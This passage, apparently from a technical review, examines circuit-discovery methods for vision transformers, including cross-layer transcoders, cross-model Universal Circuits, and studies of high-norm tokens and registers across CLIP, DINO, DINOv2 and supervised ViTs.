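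The choice of layers the probe reads from also affects the circuit. Since MAE spreads class information over many layers, a researcher might train the probe on the class tokens from every layer. The circuit would then need edges from each layer directly to the probe's score, which would make MAE's circuit look more spread out than that of a supervised ViT with a normal output.

Vilas and colleagues found a related problem when they trained probes on individual tokens in every layer of a supervised ViT-B/32. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than projection with E, but their scores didn't predict which patches mattered for the model's decision. A probe can therefore find information that the model never uses. This is harder to detect in DINO and MAE, because these models make no class decision to check the probe against.

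The choice of probe doesn't always change the result. DINOv2's official classifier uses the class token and the average of the patch tokens. For each of eight DINOv2 models, Schaffer and colleagues trained a second classifier on the class token alone. Accuracy stayed within one point, and the share of images where the object scored higher changed by at most 5.1 points. However, both classifiers are linear and learned ImageNet's labels. The test also measured patch scores, so it doesn't show whether the two would produce the same circuit.

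One way to measure how a probe affects the circuit would be to train the same kind of probe on every model, including the supervised ViT and CLIP, which already have built-in outputs. If the supervised ViT's circuits for the probe and for its built-in score had a Jaccard similarity of 0.7, the probe would change the circuit little more than a different sample of images would. A similarity of 0.3 would suggest that a probe's circuit in MAE should not be compared with the circuit for a built-in output in another model.

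Circuit methods can also avoid classes. For their curve circuits, Kim and colleagues started from the activation of a single feature, which every model with an SAE can provide. To compare two models, the researcher then has to decide which of their features correspond, and the circuits are no longer tied to anything the models are used for.

| Method | Output it starts from | What else it needs | Use on DINO or MAE |
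|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based decomposition, Gandelsman and colleagues | Image vector in a space shared with text | The model's text encoder, a pool of sentences, images | No, because there is no text encoder |
| Decomposition of head weights, Gentile and colleagues | The same shared space | The model's text encoder, a dictionary of concepts | No, for the same reason |
| Mapping into CLIP, Balasubramanian and colleagues | Any image vector | A separate CLIP model, images without labels | Tested on DINO, with labels limited to what CLIP represents |
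| Class-embedding projection, Vilas and colleagues | Class scores | A check that high patch scores fall on the object | Only with a probe |
| Vi-CD, Żukowska and colleagues | Class scores | Pairs of images with and without the object | Only with a probe |
| Residual replacement model, Kim and colleagues | Class scores or one feature's activation | An SAE for each layer, typical activations from a dataset | Without a probe if it starts from a feature |

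## Cross-layer transcoders: comparing circuits between models

Most of the methods above trace a circuit backwards from an output, which makes it hard to compare models that have no class scores. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids part of this problem. It is a sparse dictionary trained to approximate all of a model's MLPs, and its weights give a connection strength for any two features in different layers. A researcher can therefore draw the same kind of graph for DINO as for a supervised ViT, without choosing a class or an image.

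### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Kim and colleagues had to recompute their edges for every image because their features came from SAEs. One SAE feature affects another through an MLP, so the effect depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active. A transcoder replaces the MLP with sparse features that predict the MLP's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced this approach to language-model circuits to describe how a circuit behaves in general, not only on one input.

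An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders will each list it, and the circuit becomes larger than it needs to be. Anthropic therefore proposed the CLT, in which a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. For layer l, let x(l) be the MLP's input and y(l) its output. The CLT computes

z(l) = φ(E(l) x(l))

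ŷ(l) = Σₖ D(k→l) z(k), for k from 1 to l

The encoder E(l) turns the input into feature activations, and φ sets the weak ones to zero. The decoder D(k→l) specifies what each feature of layer k adds to the MLP output of layer l. Training minimises the squared error between ŷ(l) and y(l) over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity.

Suppose a model has two layers and a residual stream of two numbers, one for stripes and one for zebras, with attention and normalisation ignored. A patch enters the first MLP as (3, 1). Feature A has the encoder vector (1, 0), so its activation is 3. For each unit of activation, it writes (0, 1) to the first MLP's output and (0, 0.5) to the second's. The first predicted output is therefore (0, 3), and the residual stream becomes (3, 4). Feature B in the second layer has the encoder vector (0, 1), so its activation is 4, and it writes (0, 1) per unit. The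 second predicted output combines both features: 3 × (0, 0.5) + 4 × (0, 1) = (0, 5.5).

The connection weight from A to B is the dot product of what A writes before layer 2 and what B reads: (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1. A's activation is 3 on this image, so A supplies 3 of the 4 units of B's activation. The other unit was already in the stream. On another image, A's activation might be 5 or 0, but the weight would still be 1.

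Fixed weights are useful for comparing models because they don't vary with the choice of photographs, as circuits can. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for one class in one model varied with the sample of images, so a circuit from CLIP and one from DINO could differ for the same reason. But the calculation of the weight between A and B assumes that both belong to the same token. If stripes in a patch affect the class token only because an attention head copies the information across, the weight doesn't include that route.

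### How well the transcoders replace CLIP's MLPs

A CLT's weights are informative about a ViT only if the two compute much the same thing. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. They trained CLTs with 12,288 features per layer, 16 times the dimension of the activations. In most settings, the CLTs explained between 89 and 95 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the best CLT explained at least 96 per cent in the first and last layers but only about 86 per cent around layers 7 to 9.

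Errors in one layer also change the input to the next. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore replaced the real outputs with the CLT's as the model ran, and measured how well CLIP still classified images from written class names. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version that keeps 128 active features per token.

| MLP outputs replaced | ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 |
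|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Class token, all layers | 61.7 | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.1 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| All tokens, all layers | 51.1 | 68.9 | 80.9 |

The almost perfect class token results may depend little on the CLT. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing the direct contributions of CLIP's MLPs with averages lowered accuracy by only about one point in ViT-L/14. If the MLPs matter as little to the final class token here, a CLT that reproduced their outputs poorly would still score well. Repeating the class token test with average MLP outputs in place of the CLT's would show how much of the accuracy depends on the CLT.

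Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the class token's MLP outputs in every layer of ViT-B/32 and tested the model on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original, but the model gave a different answer for 10.4 per cent of the images. When they replaced the patch tokens' outputs instead, 35.2 per cent of the answers changed.

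The drop in the last row matters more for circuits, which usually start from the patches in early layers, where Kim and colleagues found their curve detectors. A graph of the CLT's features could describe the last layers of CLIP well and still misrepresent how the early layers build those features. ViT-B/16 lost much less accuracy than ViT-B/32, so how well the CLT imitates the model varies even between two CLIP models. It could vary more between CLIP and DINO, which Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test.

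### Reading a global graph from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained separate CLTs on CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT. Each CLT has 6,144 features per layer, which the researchers call concepts. They wanted CLTs that reconstruct the MLPs well while keeping each feature specific to one thing, so they tested several feature counts and sparsity penalties on CLIP ViT-B/32. They then used the chosen settings for every model, although different settings may work better for DINO.

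They extract two kinds of graph. The global concept circuit is meant to describe how features are connected across images in general, while the instance concept circuit describes one image.

For the global circuit, the weight from feature s to a later feature t follows the same calculation as in the two-layer example:

w(s→t) = (Σₗ d(s, l)) · e(t)

Here d(s, l) is what s writes to the MLP output of layer l, the sum covers the layers whose output reaches t, and e(t) is t's encoder vector.

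Many of these weights are misleading. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and two unrelated features can have a large weight between them by accident. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central obstacle to moving from circuits for single examples to global circuits.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer language model, where the strongest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a simple size cut-off would not separate them.

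Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active together over a dataset:

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) · w(s→t)

Each edge's weight is multiplied by how often its two features are active together. A weight of 2 between features that are active together 1 per cent of the time becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 at 20 per cent becomes 0.1, so the second edge now counts for more. The multiplication removes connections that the model hardly ever uses. It also makes the graph depend on the dataset again, though no longer on a single image. A dataset with many dogs would strengthen the edges between dog features without any change to the model.

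The full graph has too many edges to read, so Chen and colleagues extract a smaller graph for each class. They start from the last-layer features that are most active on images of that class, then work backwards to select features in earlier layers, much as Kim and colleagues did.

### Removing the ten strongest concepts

Chen and colleagues tested the global graphs on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they found the ten earlier concepts with the highest edge weights, replaced their activations with averages, and measured accuracy. They repeated the test with concepts chosen at random, by the raw weights, or by co-activation alone.

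| Concepts averaged out | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by weight times co-activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Share of original accuracy lost in the last test | 63% | 18% | 37% |

In all three models, the combined weights picked out more important concepts than either part did alone. The method therefore carries over between pretraining objectives, at least for finding features that matter for a class.

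CLIP lost 63 per cent of its accuracy and DINO only 18 per cent. DINO may spread the information about a class over more features, so that enough remain after ten are removed. Alternatively, DINO's CLT may be a worse match for its MLPs and miss some of the features that matter. The classifier added to DINO could also contribute, since it would be less sensitive to the loss of a few image properties if it draws on many.

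Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so small differences should be treated cautiously. DINO's difference between the raw and the combined weights is smaller than that, at 0.05. The case for multiplying by co-activation is therefore strong for CLIP and the supervised ViT but weak for DINO.

These tests also examine the graph's nodes more than its edges. Suppose the graph has an edge from "whiskers" in layer 4 to "cat" in layer 9. Averaging out the whiskers feature may lower accuracy on cats, but it would also do so if the information reached the output by another path, through an attention head or a different feature. To test the edge, a researcher would have to block the effect of "whiskers" on "cat" and leave its other effects in place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

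### Circuits for single images

To build an instance circuit, Chen and colleagues use attribution patching, as Kim and colleagues did, but measure each feature's activation from zero instead of its median. They add up the values over all tokens and keep the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the circuit for a photograph of a school bus runs from features for "blue" and "grid" through "wheels" and "windows" to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

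In all three models, these circuits were more faithful and complete than circuits made from SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity. For CLIP, the average advantage in faithfulness was 24.4 per cent. These results don't show that CLTs would beat Kim and colleagues' SAE circuits, because Chen and colleagues describe attribution patching without the gradient correction that helped so much in CLIP.

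They also used the instance circuits to remove a misleading cue. On Waterbirds, they built one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They averaged out the features that appeared in only one circuit, since features in both probably identify the bird. CLIP's accuracy for water birds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while its accuracy for land birds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. The same procedure with an SAE reached only 0.53 for water birds on land. Averaging out random highly active features lowered that accuracy to 0.22, so the choice of features mattered. They reported this edit only for CLIP ViT-B/32.

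They used the global graph to find misleading cues without anyone having to suggest candidates first. In the supervised ViT-B/16, they looked for concepts that are strongly connected to a class but rarely occur with it in a broader collection of images. This turned up graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Kim and colleagues had already found the graffiti feature in a supervised ViT, using a different dictionary and a different way of tracing edges, so the feature is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

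However, the search can also pick out accidental connections, since these too can have strong weights between features that are rarely active together. A person still has to check that a candidate affects the model's answers, as the freight car example does.

### Three models, three wiring patterns

To compare pretraining objectives, Chen and colleagues added up the global edge weights between each pair of layers, which reduces thousands of features to a graph with one node per layer. They did this for three models with the same basic architecture, ViT-B/16, trained as CLIP, DINO and a supervised classifier. They also drew each model's "cat" circuit.

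| Model | Where connections are strongest | What the researchers link it to |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Among deep layers, with weak connections in the middle | High-level concepts and good generalisation |
| DINO | Among shallow and middle layers | Colours and textures, and good results on tasks that label every patch |
| Supervised ViT | Between neighbouring layers | Gradual development, with a "cat" concept by layer 8 |

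If these patterns are real, they would explain how two models can share features and still process an image differently. But each objective has only one checkpoint and one CLT, so the difference between DINO and the supervised ViT may be no larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The training data also differ.

Edge strengths are also hard to compare between separate CLTs. Doubling a feature's encoder weights and threshold while halving its decoder weights doubles its activation but doesn't change what it adds to each reconstruction. Its sparsity penalty also stays the same, because it depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector. The training loss therefore hardly changes, but the edges into the feature become twice as strong and the edges out of it half as strong. Chen and colleagues rescaled the activations so that their average size is the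 same in every layer, which helps but doesn't determine the scale of individual features.

Because the raw weights are multiplied by co-activation, edge strength also depends on how often features are active together. If deep features in CLIP are active together 20 per cent of the time and those in DINO 5 per cent, CLIP's edges will be four times as strong even if the raw weights are identical. "Dense connections in deep layers" might then mean that many of CLIP's deep features are active on the same ImageNet photographs. Separate layer graphs for the raw weights and the co-activation rates would show whether this is the case.

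CLTs reflect attention only indirectly, although Shekhar and colleagues' similarity scores suggest that much of the difference between objectives lies there. The type of token matters too. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that in CLIP, MLP outputs for patch tokens drew mostly on features from the same layer, while those for the class token drew on features from many earlier layers. Chen and colleagues trained on both types together, and a ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens and only one class token. A graph for the class token alone could look quite different from one that the patches dominate.

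CLIP also depended heavily on its last layers when Gandelsman and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged layers out, which gives some independent support for its pattern here. But DINOv2, which learned without captions, depended heavily on its last layers too, so an emphasis on late layers may come from something other than matching images to text.

The weakest part of the comparison is the link between connection strength and what each model does well, because Chen and colleagues drew it after seeing the graphs. If DINO had shown strong deep connections instead, they could have argued that these explained its good results on patch labelling because late layers combine parts into whole objects. A proper test would need a new prediction. For example, if strong shallow and middle connections help a model label patches, then DINO checkpoints with stronger connections in those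 layers should label patches better, and weakening the connections should make labelling worse.

### When the transcoder takes a shortcut

Even a perfect reconstruction can come from a CLT with the wrong wiring. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network of two MLP layers. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer finds out which pairs differ:

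e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The inputs are +1 or −1, so one of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if they don't. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on this network reproduced every output without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features detected the four input combinations that make the statement true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's graph therefore goes from the inputs to the answer in one step, although the network computes it in two.

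The sparsity penalty favors having an early feature write to a later layer over giving the later layer its own feature. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, that length is √2, or about 1.41. If two features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 2.

Language models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 Small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's circuits came from the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders the contributions grew steadily with depth. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in either model.

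If the same happens in ViTs, it could affect the three wiring patterns differently. CLIP's dense deep connections are the opposite of what the shortcut would produce, so they are harder to dismiss. DINO's strong shallow and middle connections are closer to what the shortcut would produce. The supervised ViT's connections between neighbouring layers suggest that its CLT didn't skip many steps, though a graph of whole layers could easily hide individual shortcuts.

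Single-layer transcoders would be a good check, because if the three patterns also appeared with them, a shortcut across layers couldn't be the cause. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders replaced CLIP's MLPs about as well as CLTs did. When the MLPs in all layers of ViT-B/32 were replaced for all tokens, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 70.1 per cent with single-layer transcoders and 68.9 per cent with CLTs. Some doubt would remain, because toy examples from Transformer Circuits Thread show that a single-layer transcoder can also match outputs while using a different mechanism.

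### Universal Circuits

Chen and colleagues trained each model's CLT separately, so feature 500 in CLIP has no particular relation to feature 500 in DINO. Their graphs can show that the models have strong connections in different layers, but not whether the connected features are the same across models.

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues addressed this by extending CLTs across models as well as layers. The result, which they call Universal Circuits, combines the CLT's links between layers with the shared feature list of their universal sparse autoencoder. They trained the dictionaries on pairs of large vision models, with one loss that encourages sparse features and another that keeps the models' outputs close to the originals.

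For each class, they pruned the features to a small circuit in each model and then took the features that appeared in both circuits, usually a few hundred. These shared features alone achieved 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds more features per pair were universal in the dictionary but appeared in only one of the two circuits.

This is the most direct evidence so far that different vision models can use the same features in several layers to classify objects. The earlier autoencoder covered only the last layer and didn't test whether shared features produce a model's answers.

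The percentages are relative to the full circuit's accuracy, not the original model's. If a model were 80 per cent accurate and its full circuit 70 per cent, a shared part that retained 89 per cent of the circuit's accuracy would be 62.3 per cent accurate, or 78 per cent of the model's accuracy. The abstract doesn't compare the accuracy of the full circuits with that of the original models. Chatzoudis and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that this gap could be large if the circuits replace early computation on patches.

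It also doesn't name the pairs of models or give the number of classes or the dictionary size. The choice of pairs matters a great deal because a high score for CLIP and SigLIP, which have similar objectives, or for two sizes of DINOv2, which share an origin, would be little evidence about a pair such as CLIP and MAE.

The abstract also reports no baselines. A random set of a few hundred active features might recover much of the accuracy, since a few late-layer features can be enough to identify a rabbit. Training a separate CLT on each model would help show how much of the sharing comes from joint training, which favours features that serve both models.

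Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that large vision models use shared multi-layer algorithms, but the accuracy of the intersection doesn't fully establish this. For example, the shared features for "rabbit" might include one in a late layer that writes strongly to the output. Both models could then classify rabbits well from the intersection, even if one builds that feature from long ears and the other from fur and whiskers. CLTs make this harder to rule out because they tend to take shortcuts, in which an early feature writes directly to later layers. One test would be to remove the shared early features and check whether the same shared late features weaken in both models.

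They also transferred a class from one model to another without any gradient steps in the second model, a method they call model surgery. This is a stronger test because it uses the shared features to change a model's behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly used a crosscoder to transfer a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen.

The transfer would be good evidence that part of a circuit can work in both models if the second model had no rabbit feature and could recognise rabbits after receiving several connected features from the first. If it already had a rabbit feature and lacked only an output for the class, the surgery would mainly add a label. The strength of the evidence also depends on the second model's accuracy for the new class, which the abstract doesn't give.

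### Shared features with different connections

The wiring contrast and Universal Circuits seem to point in opposite directions, but they measure different things. Consider two models that recognise rabbits from the same two features:

Model A: score = 0.8 · ears + 0.2 · fur

Model B: score = 0.3 · ears + 0.7 · fur

Both models give a high score to a rabbit with clearly visible ears and fur, so the shared features preserve the accuracy of both circuits. If grass hides the ears, model A's score falls by up to 80 per cent and model B's by 30 per cent. The features carry over, but the models will make different mistakes. This fits Thasarathan and colleagues' interpretation that some features are kept in only one model's circuit because models weight shared concepts differently.

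Two models' circuits can also look different because the models carry out the same procedure at different depths. One model might detect stripes in layer 2 and zebras in layer 5, while another does the same in layers 6 and 9. Chen and colleagues' layer graphs would then have strong connections in different places, even though the sequence of features is identical. This is realistic, given the differences in depth that Raghu and colleagues found between ViTs and convolutional networks.

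Together, the two studies make shared features more plausible than shared circuits. Someone could test this by training Universal Circuits on Chen and colleagues' three models and comparing the weight between the same two features in each. Comparing two supervised ViTs with different random initializations would show how much these weights vary when the objective stays the same. If the weights differed much more between CLIP and DINO than between the two supervised ViTs, the training objective or the data would be a likely cause.

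Even with a shared dictionary, switching off the graffiti feature in both the supervised ViT and CLIP might therefore correct many mistakes in one model and almost none in the other.

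## High-norm tokens: a mechanism tested in several families

Researchers rarely check one another's circuits in new model families. The main exception is work on high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors have a far larger norm, or length, than others in the same model. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) proposed that large ViTs use these tokens to store information about the whole image. Other groups have since tested parts of this claim in models trained with labels, with captions, and on images alone.

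### Background patches as storage

The work began with a puzzle about LOST, an algorithm that uses a ViT's features to find objects without labels. LOST placed a correct box in 61.9 per cent of the images in a standard test set with DINO, but in only 35.3 per cent with DINOv2, a stronger model on most tasks. DINOv2's attention maps also had bright spots in empty parts of the background. In the largest model, DINOv2-g, these spots fell on tokens with very high norms. Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent exceeded 150. A base-size DINO model had no such group of high-norm tokens.

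Darcet and colleagues suggested that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches that add little information. In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, for example, dozens of sky patches look almost the same. The model can discard one patch's content and use its token to store and process information about the whole image. In DINOv2-g, the high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them.

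To test whether the patches were redundant, the researchers compared each patch's vector with those of its four neighbours, right after the model turned the pixels into vectors. Patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their neighbours. The researchers then trained linear models to recover different kinds of information from a single output token.

| DINOv2-g | Normal token | High-norm token |
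|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, correct (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error when reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet classes (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Accuracy on aircraft models (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than ordinary patch tokens do. Their advantage in image classification is small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft, perhaps because a random patch of sky or runway rarely helps to tell two aircraft apart.

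The proposed remedy was to add registers, extra tokens with a learned starting value. The model can write to them in every layer, and they are discarded at the end. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (a supervised recipe, also written DeiT3) with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three families. A register also took over their role. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a classifier given one high-norm token identified 73.3 per cent of aircraft, and in a model with one register, a classifier given the register identified 71.1 per cent.

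The practical benefit varied more. Registers raised LOST's score from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but lowered it slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1. The explanation was also tested less broadly than the remedy, because the tests of what the tokens contain used only DINOv2.

### The neurons that create high-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows how the high norms arise. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they appear after the MLP in layer 6, and the class token then attends strongly to the same patches. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP have consistently high activations on these patches. The paper calls such neurons "register neurons".

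To find them automatically, they first mark the set O of positions whose norm exceeds a threshold in each image. They then score every MLP neuron n in the layers up to the point where the outliers form:

score(n) = average over images of [(1/|O|) Σₚ aₙ(p)], for p in O

Here aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at position p. The neurons with the highest scores are the candidates. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 75 and the top 10 neurons for OpenCLIP, and a threshold of 150 and the top 45 for DINOv2-L, where the outliers form at layer 17.

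To test whether these neurons cause the outliers or merely activate strongly on them, the researchers moved the activations to other patches. For example, if a register neuron had an activation of 40 on a patch of sky and almost zero elsewhere, they set it to 40 on a patch of their choice and to zero everywhere else. They did the same for the other register neurons. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. Copying the same large activations into randomly chosen neurons didn't have this effect, so the result depends on what the register neurons write to the residual stream.

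The same edit can move the outliers out of the image. Without retraining the model, Jiang and colleagues appended a token of zeros, called a "test-time register", to its input and sent the register neurons' activations there. In DINOv2-L, this raised LOST's score from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3. OpenCLIP's accuracy didn't fall either. But setting the register neurons to zero without adding the extra token lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent, so the model needs the large activations somewhere.

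A test on typographic attacks gives causal evidence that high-norm tokens lose their local content. The researchers moved the outliers in OpenAI's CLIP onto patches that contained misleading text. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, almost the same as when they covered the text in the image (7.6 per cent). Żukowska and colleagues had weakened a circuit involved in the same kind of attack, whereas this edit uses a mechanism unrelated to text.

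Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the method on two sizes of OpenCLIP, DINOv2-L, OpenAI's CLIP and the CLIP encoder inside a LLaVA chatbot. These models cover two kinds of pretraining, but none is supervised, even though the supervised model DeiT-III also has outliers. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues later applied the method to SigLIP 2, which has severe outliers in its last few layers. The larger of their two SigLIP 2 models had two separate sources of outliers, so they had to apply the method twice. A search that stops at the first group of register neurons could therefore miss part of the mechanism in a new family.

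### The 2026 reassessment

In March 2026, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested the original claims more broadly in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. They studied DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3, along with the hierarchical models Swin and PVT.

They first distinguished two things the original paper had treated as one. An attention artifact is a patch that gets far too much of the class token's attention, while a high-norm token has an unusually long output vector. In DINOv2-G (the same size as DINOv2-g), the two coincide. In DINOv2-L, some patches dominate the attention map but don't have unusually high output norms.

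Part of this difference may arise because they measured the output of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in DINOv2-L drop there, and identified outliers in the layer before it. Wu and colleagues likewise found the strongest outliers of SigLIP 2 in its second-to-last layer. DINOv2-L may therefore use the same mechanism as DINOv2-G and then shorten the vectors in its last layer. Comparing attention and norms layer by layer would show whether it does.

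Model size is a poor predictor of outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in OpenCLIP-B, DeiT3-S and most of the Swin and PVT models, all of which have fewer than 300 million parameters. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many outliers as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had already noted outliers in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so the size limit found in DINOv2 does not hold across model families.

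The exceptions were DINO and the two smallest DINOv2 models, S and B. The original contrast between DINO and DINOv2 compared a base-size DINO with a giant DINOv2. At base size, neither has outliers, so DINO may lack them only because nobody tested a large enough version. But size can't explain why OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3 models have them. The objective could explain this, as could the data, the length of training or the distillation of the smaller DINOv2 models from a larger one.

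MAE is stronger evidence that the objective matters, since its large version has no outliers either. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because MAE's loss applies only to patches and doesn't require a summary of the image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found extreme activations on a few patch tokens in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in the large version of MAE.

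The link between high-norm tokens and redundant patches held in DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B. It was weak in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2, where patches did not resemble their neighbours whether or not their tokens had high norms.

### Local and global information across families

Baxevanakis and colleagues then repeated the tests of what the tokens contain. They counted the top 2 per cent of tokens by norm as outliers in every model, including DINOv2-S, which has no separate high-norm group and serves as a contrast. Each cell gives the result for normal tokens, then for outliers.

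| Model | Position correct (%) | Distance from true position | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 1.07 / 1.27 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
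| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 1.21 / 0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

The claim that high-norm tokens hold global information carries over best. In the three plain ViTs with real outliers, predicting the class from an outlier token is 10 to 18 points more accurate than predicting it from a normal token. The difference is only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, as expected, and about 2 in Swin-S. In PVT-b2, normal tokens do better. In every plain ViT, outlier tokens also give worse reconstructions of their own pixels than normal tokens do.

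The results for position are much less consistent. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers also do worse in the smaller ViTs, but in OpenCLIP-B, outliers have higher accuracy than normal tokens (8.2 against 6.8 per cent), and accuracy is the measure the researchers prefer. However, the outliers' average error is 6.38, larger than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre of the image. The two measures also disagree in DeiT3-M, but in the opposite direction. Normal tokens in both models contain so little information about position that outliers can't contain much less. DINOv2's loss on hidden patches probably gives its normal tokens much better information about position.

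The location of the outliers could also distort this test. Darcet and colleagues found that outliers in DINOv2 are more common near the border of the image. A linear model could learn to predict a common outlier position for any high-norm token, and it would sometimes be right without using any position information in the token. This might explain how predictions for OpenCLIP-B's outliers can be right more often and still be further off on average.

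PVT-b2's perfect score needs the same check. Its final grid has only 49 tokens, so the top 2 per cent is about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same corner, 100 per cent accuracy is easy. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead attribute the score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial structure, and found that accuracy rises steadily with the norm. A map of where the outliers occur, or a test with equal numbers of outliers and normal tokens from each position, would help separate these explanations.

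The reassessment could test registers only in DINOv2, the one family with models released both with and without them. Registers cleaned up the attention maps of DINOv2-G and raised ImageNet accuracy at every size, from 81.2 to 81.7 per cent for S and from 86.9 to 87.3 for G. Since DINOv2-S has no outliers to remove, its improvement must have another cause, such as the extra tokens themselves or variation between training runs.

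The paper incorrectly states that DINO and DINOv2 both learned from LVD-142M, the dataset that Oquab and colleagues built for DINOv2. Caron and colleagues had trained DINO on ImageNet two years earlier. The mistake affects the comparison because it rules out training data as the reason only DINOv2 develops outliers, when the data is still a possible cause.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also give DeiT3's dataset as ImageNet-22K in one place and ImageNet-1K in another, and the DeiT3 recipe exists for both. They describe the data behind the original OpenCLIP experiment as unspecified, but Darcet and colleagues name a licensed collection from Shutterstock.

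### Storage or a constant?

As with other probes, the classifiers' success doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* proposes that the large activations have a simpler role, acting as a constant that attention can add to any token. In CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest activations to zero greatly lowered accuracy, while setting them to their average over many images made almost no difference. Similarly, fixing all four registers at their average values in every layer left DINOv2-G's accuracy at 87.0 per cent and changed the accuracy of the three smaller sizes by 0.2 points or less.

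Jiang and colleagues got a similar result in OpenCLIP. After switching off the register neurons, they gave each attention head a fixed key and value, computed by averaging those of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy recovered from 55.6 to 71.3 per cent, although these keys and values contained no information about the current image.

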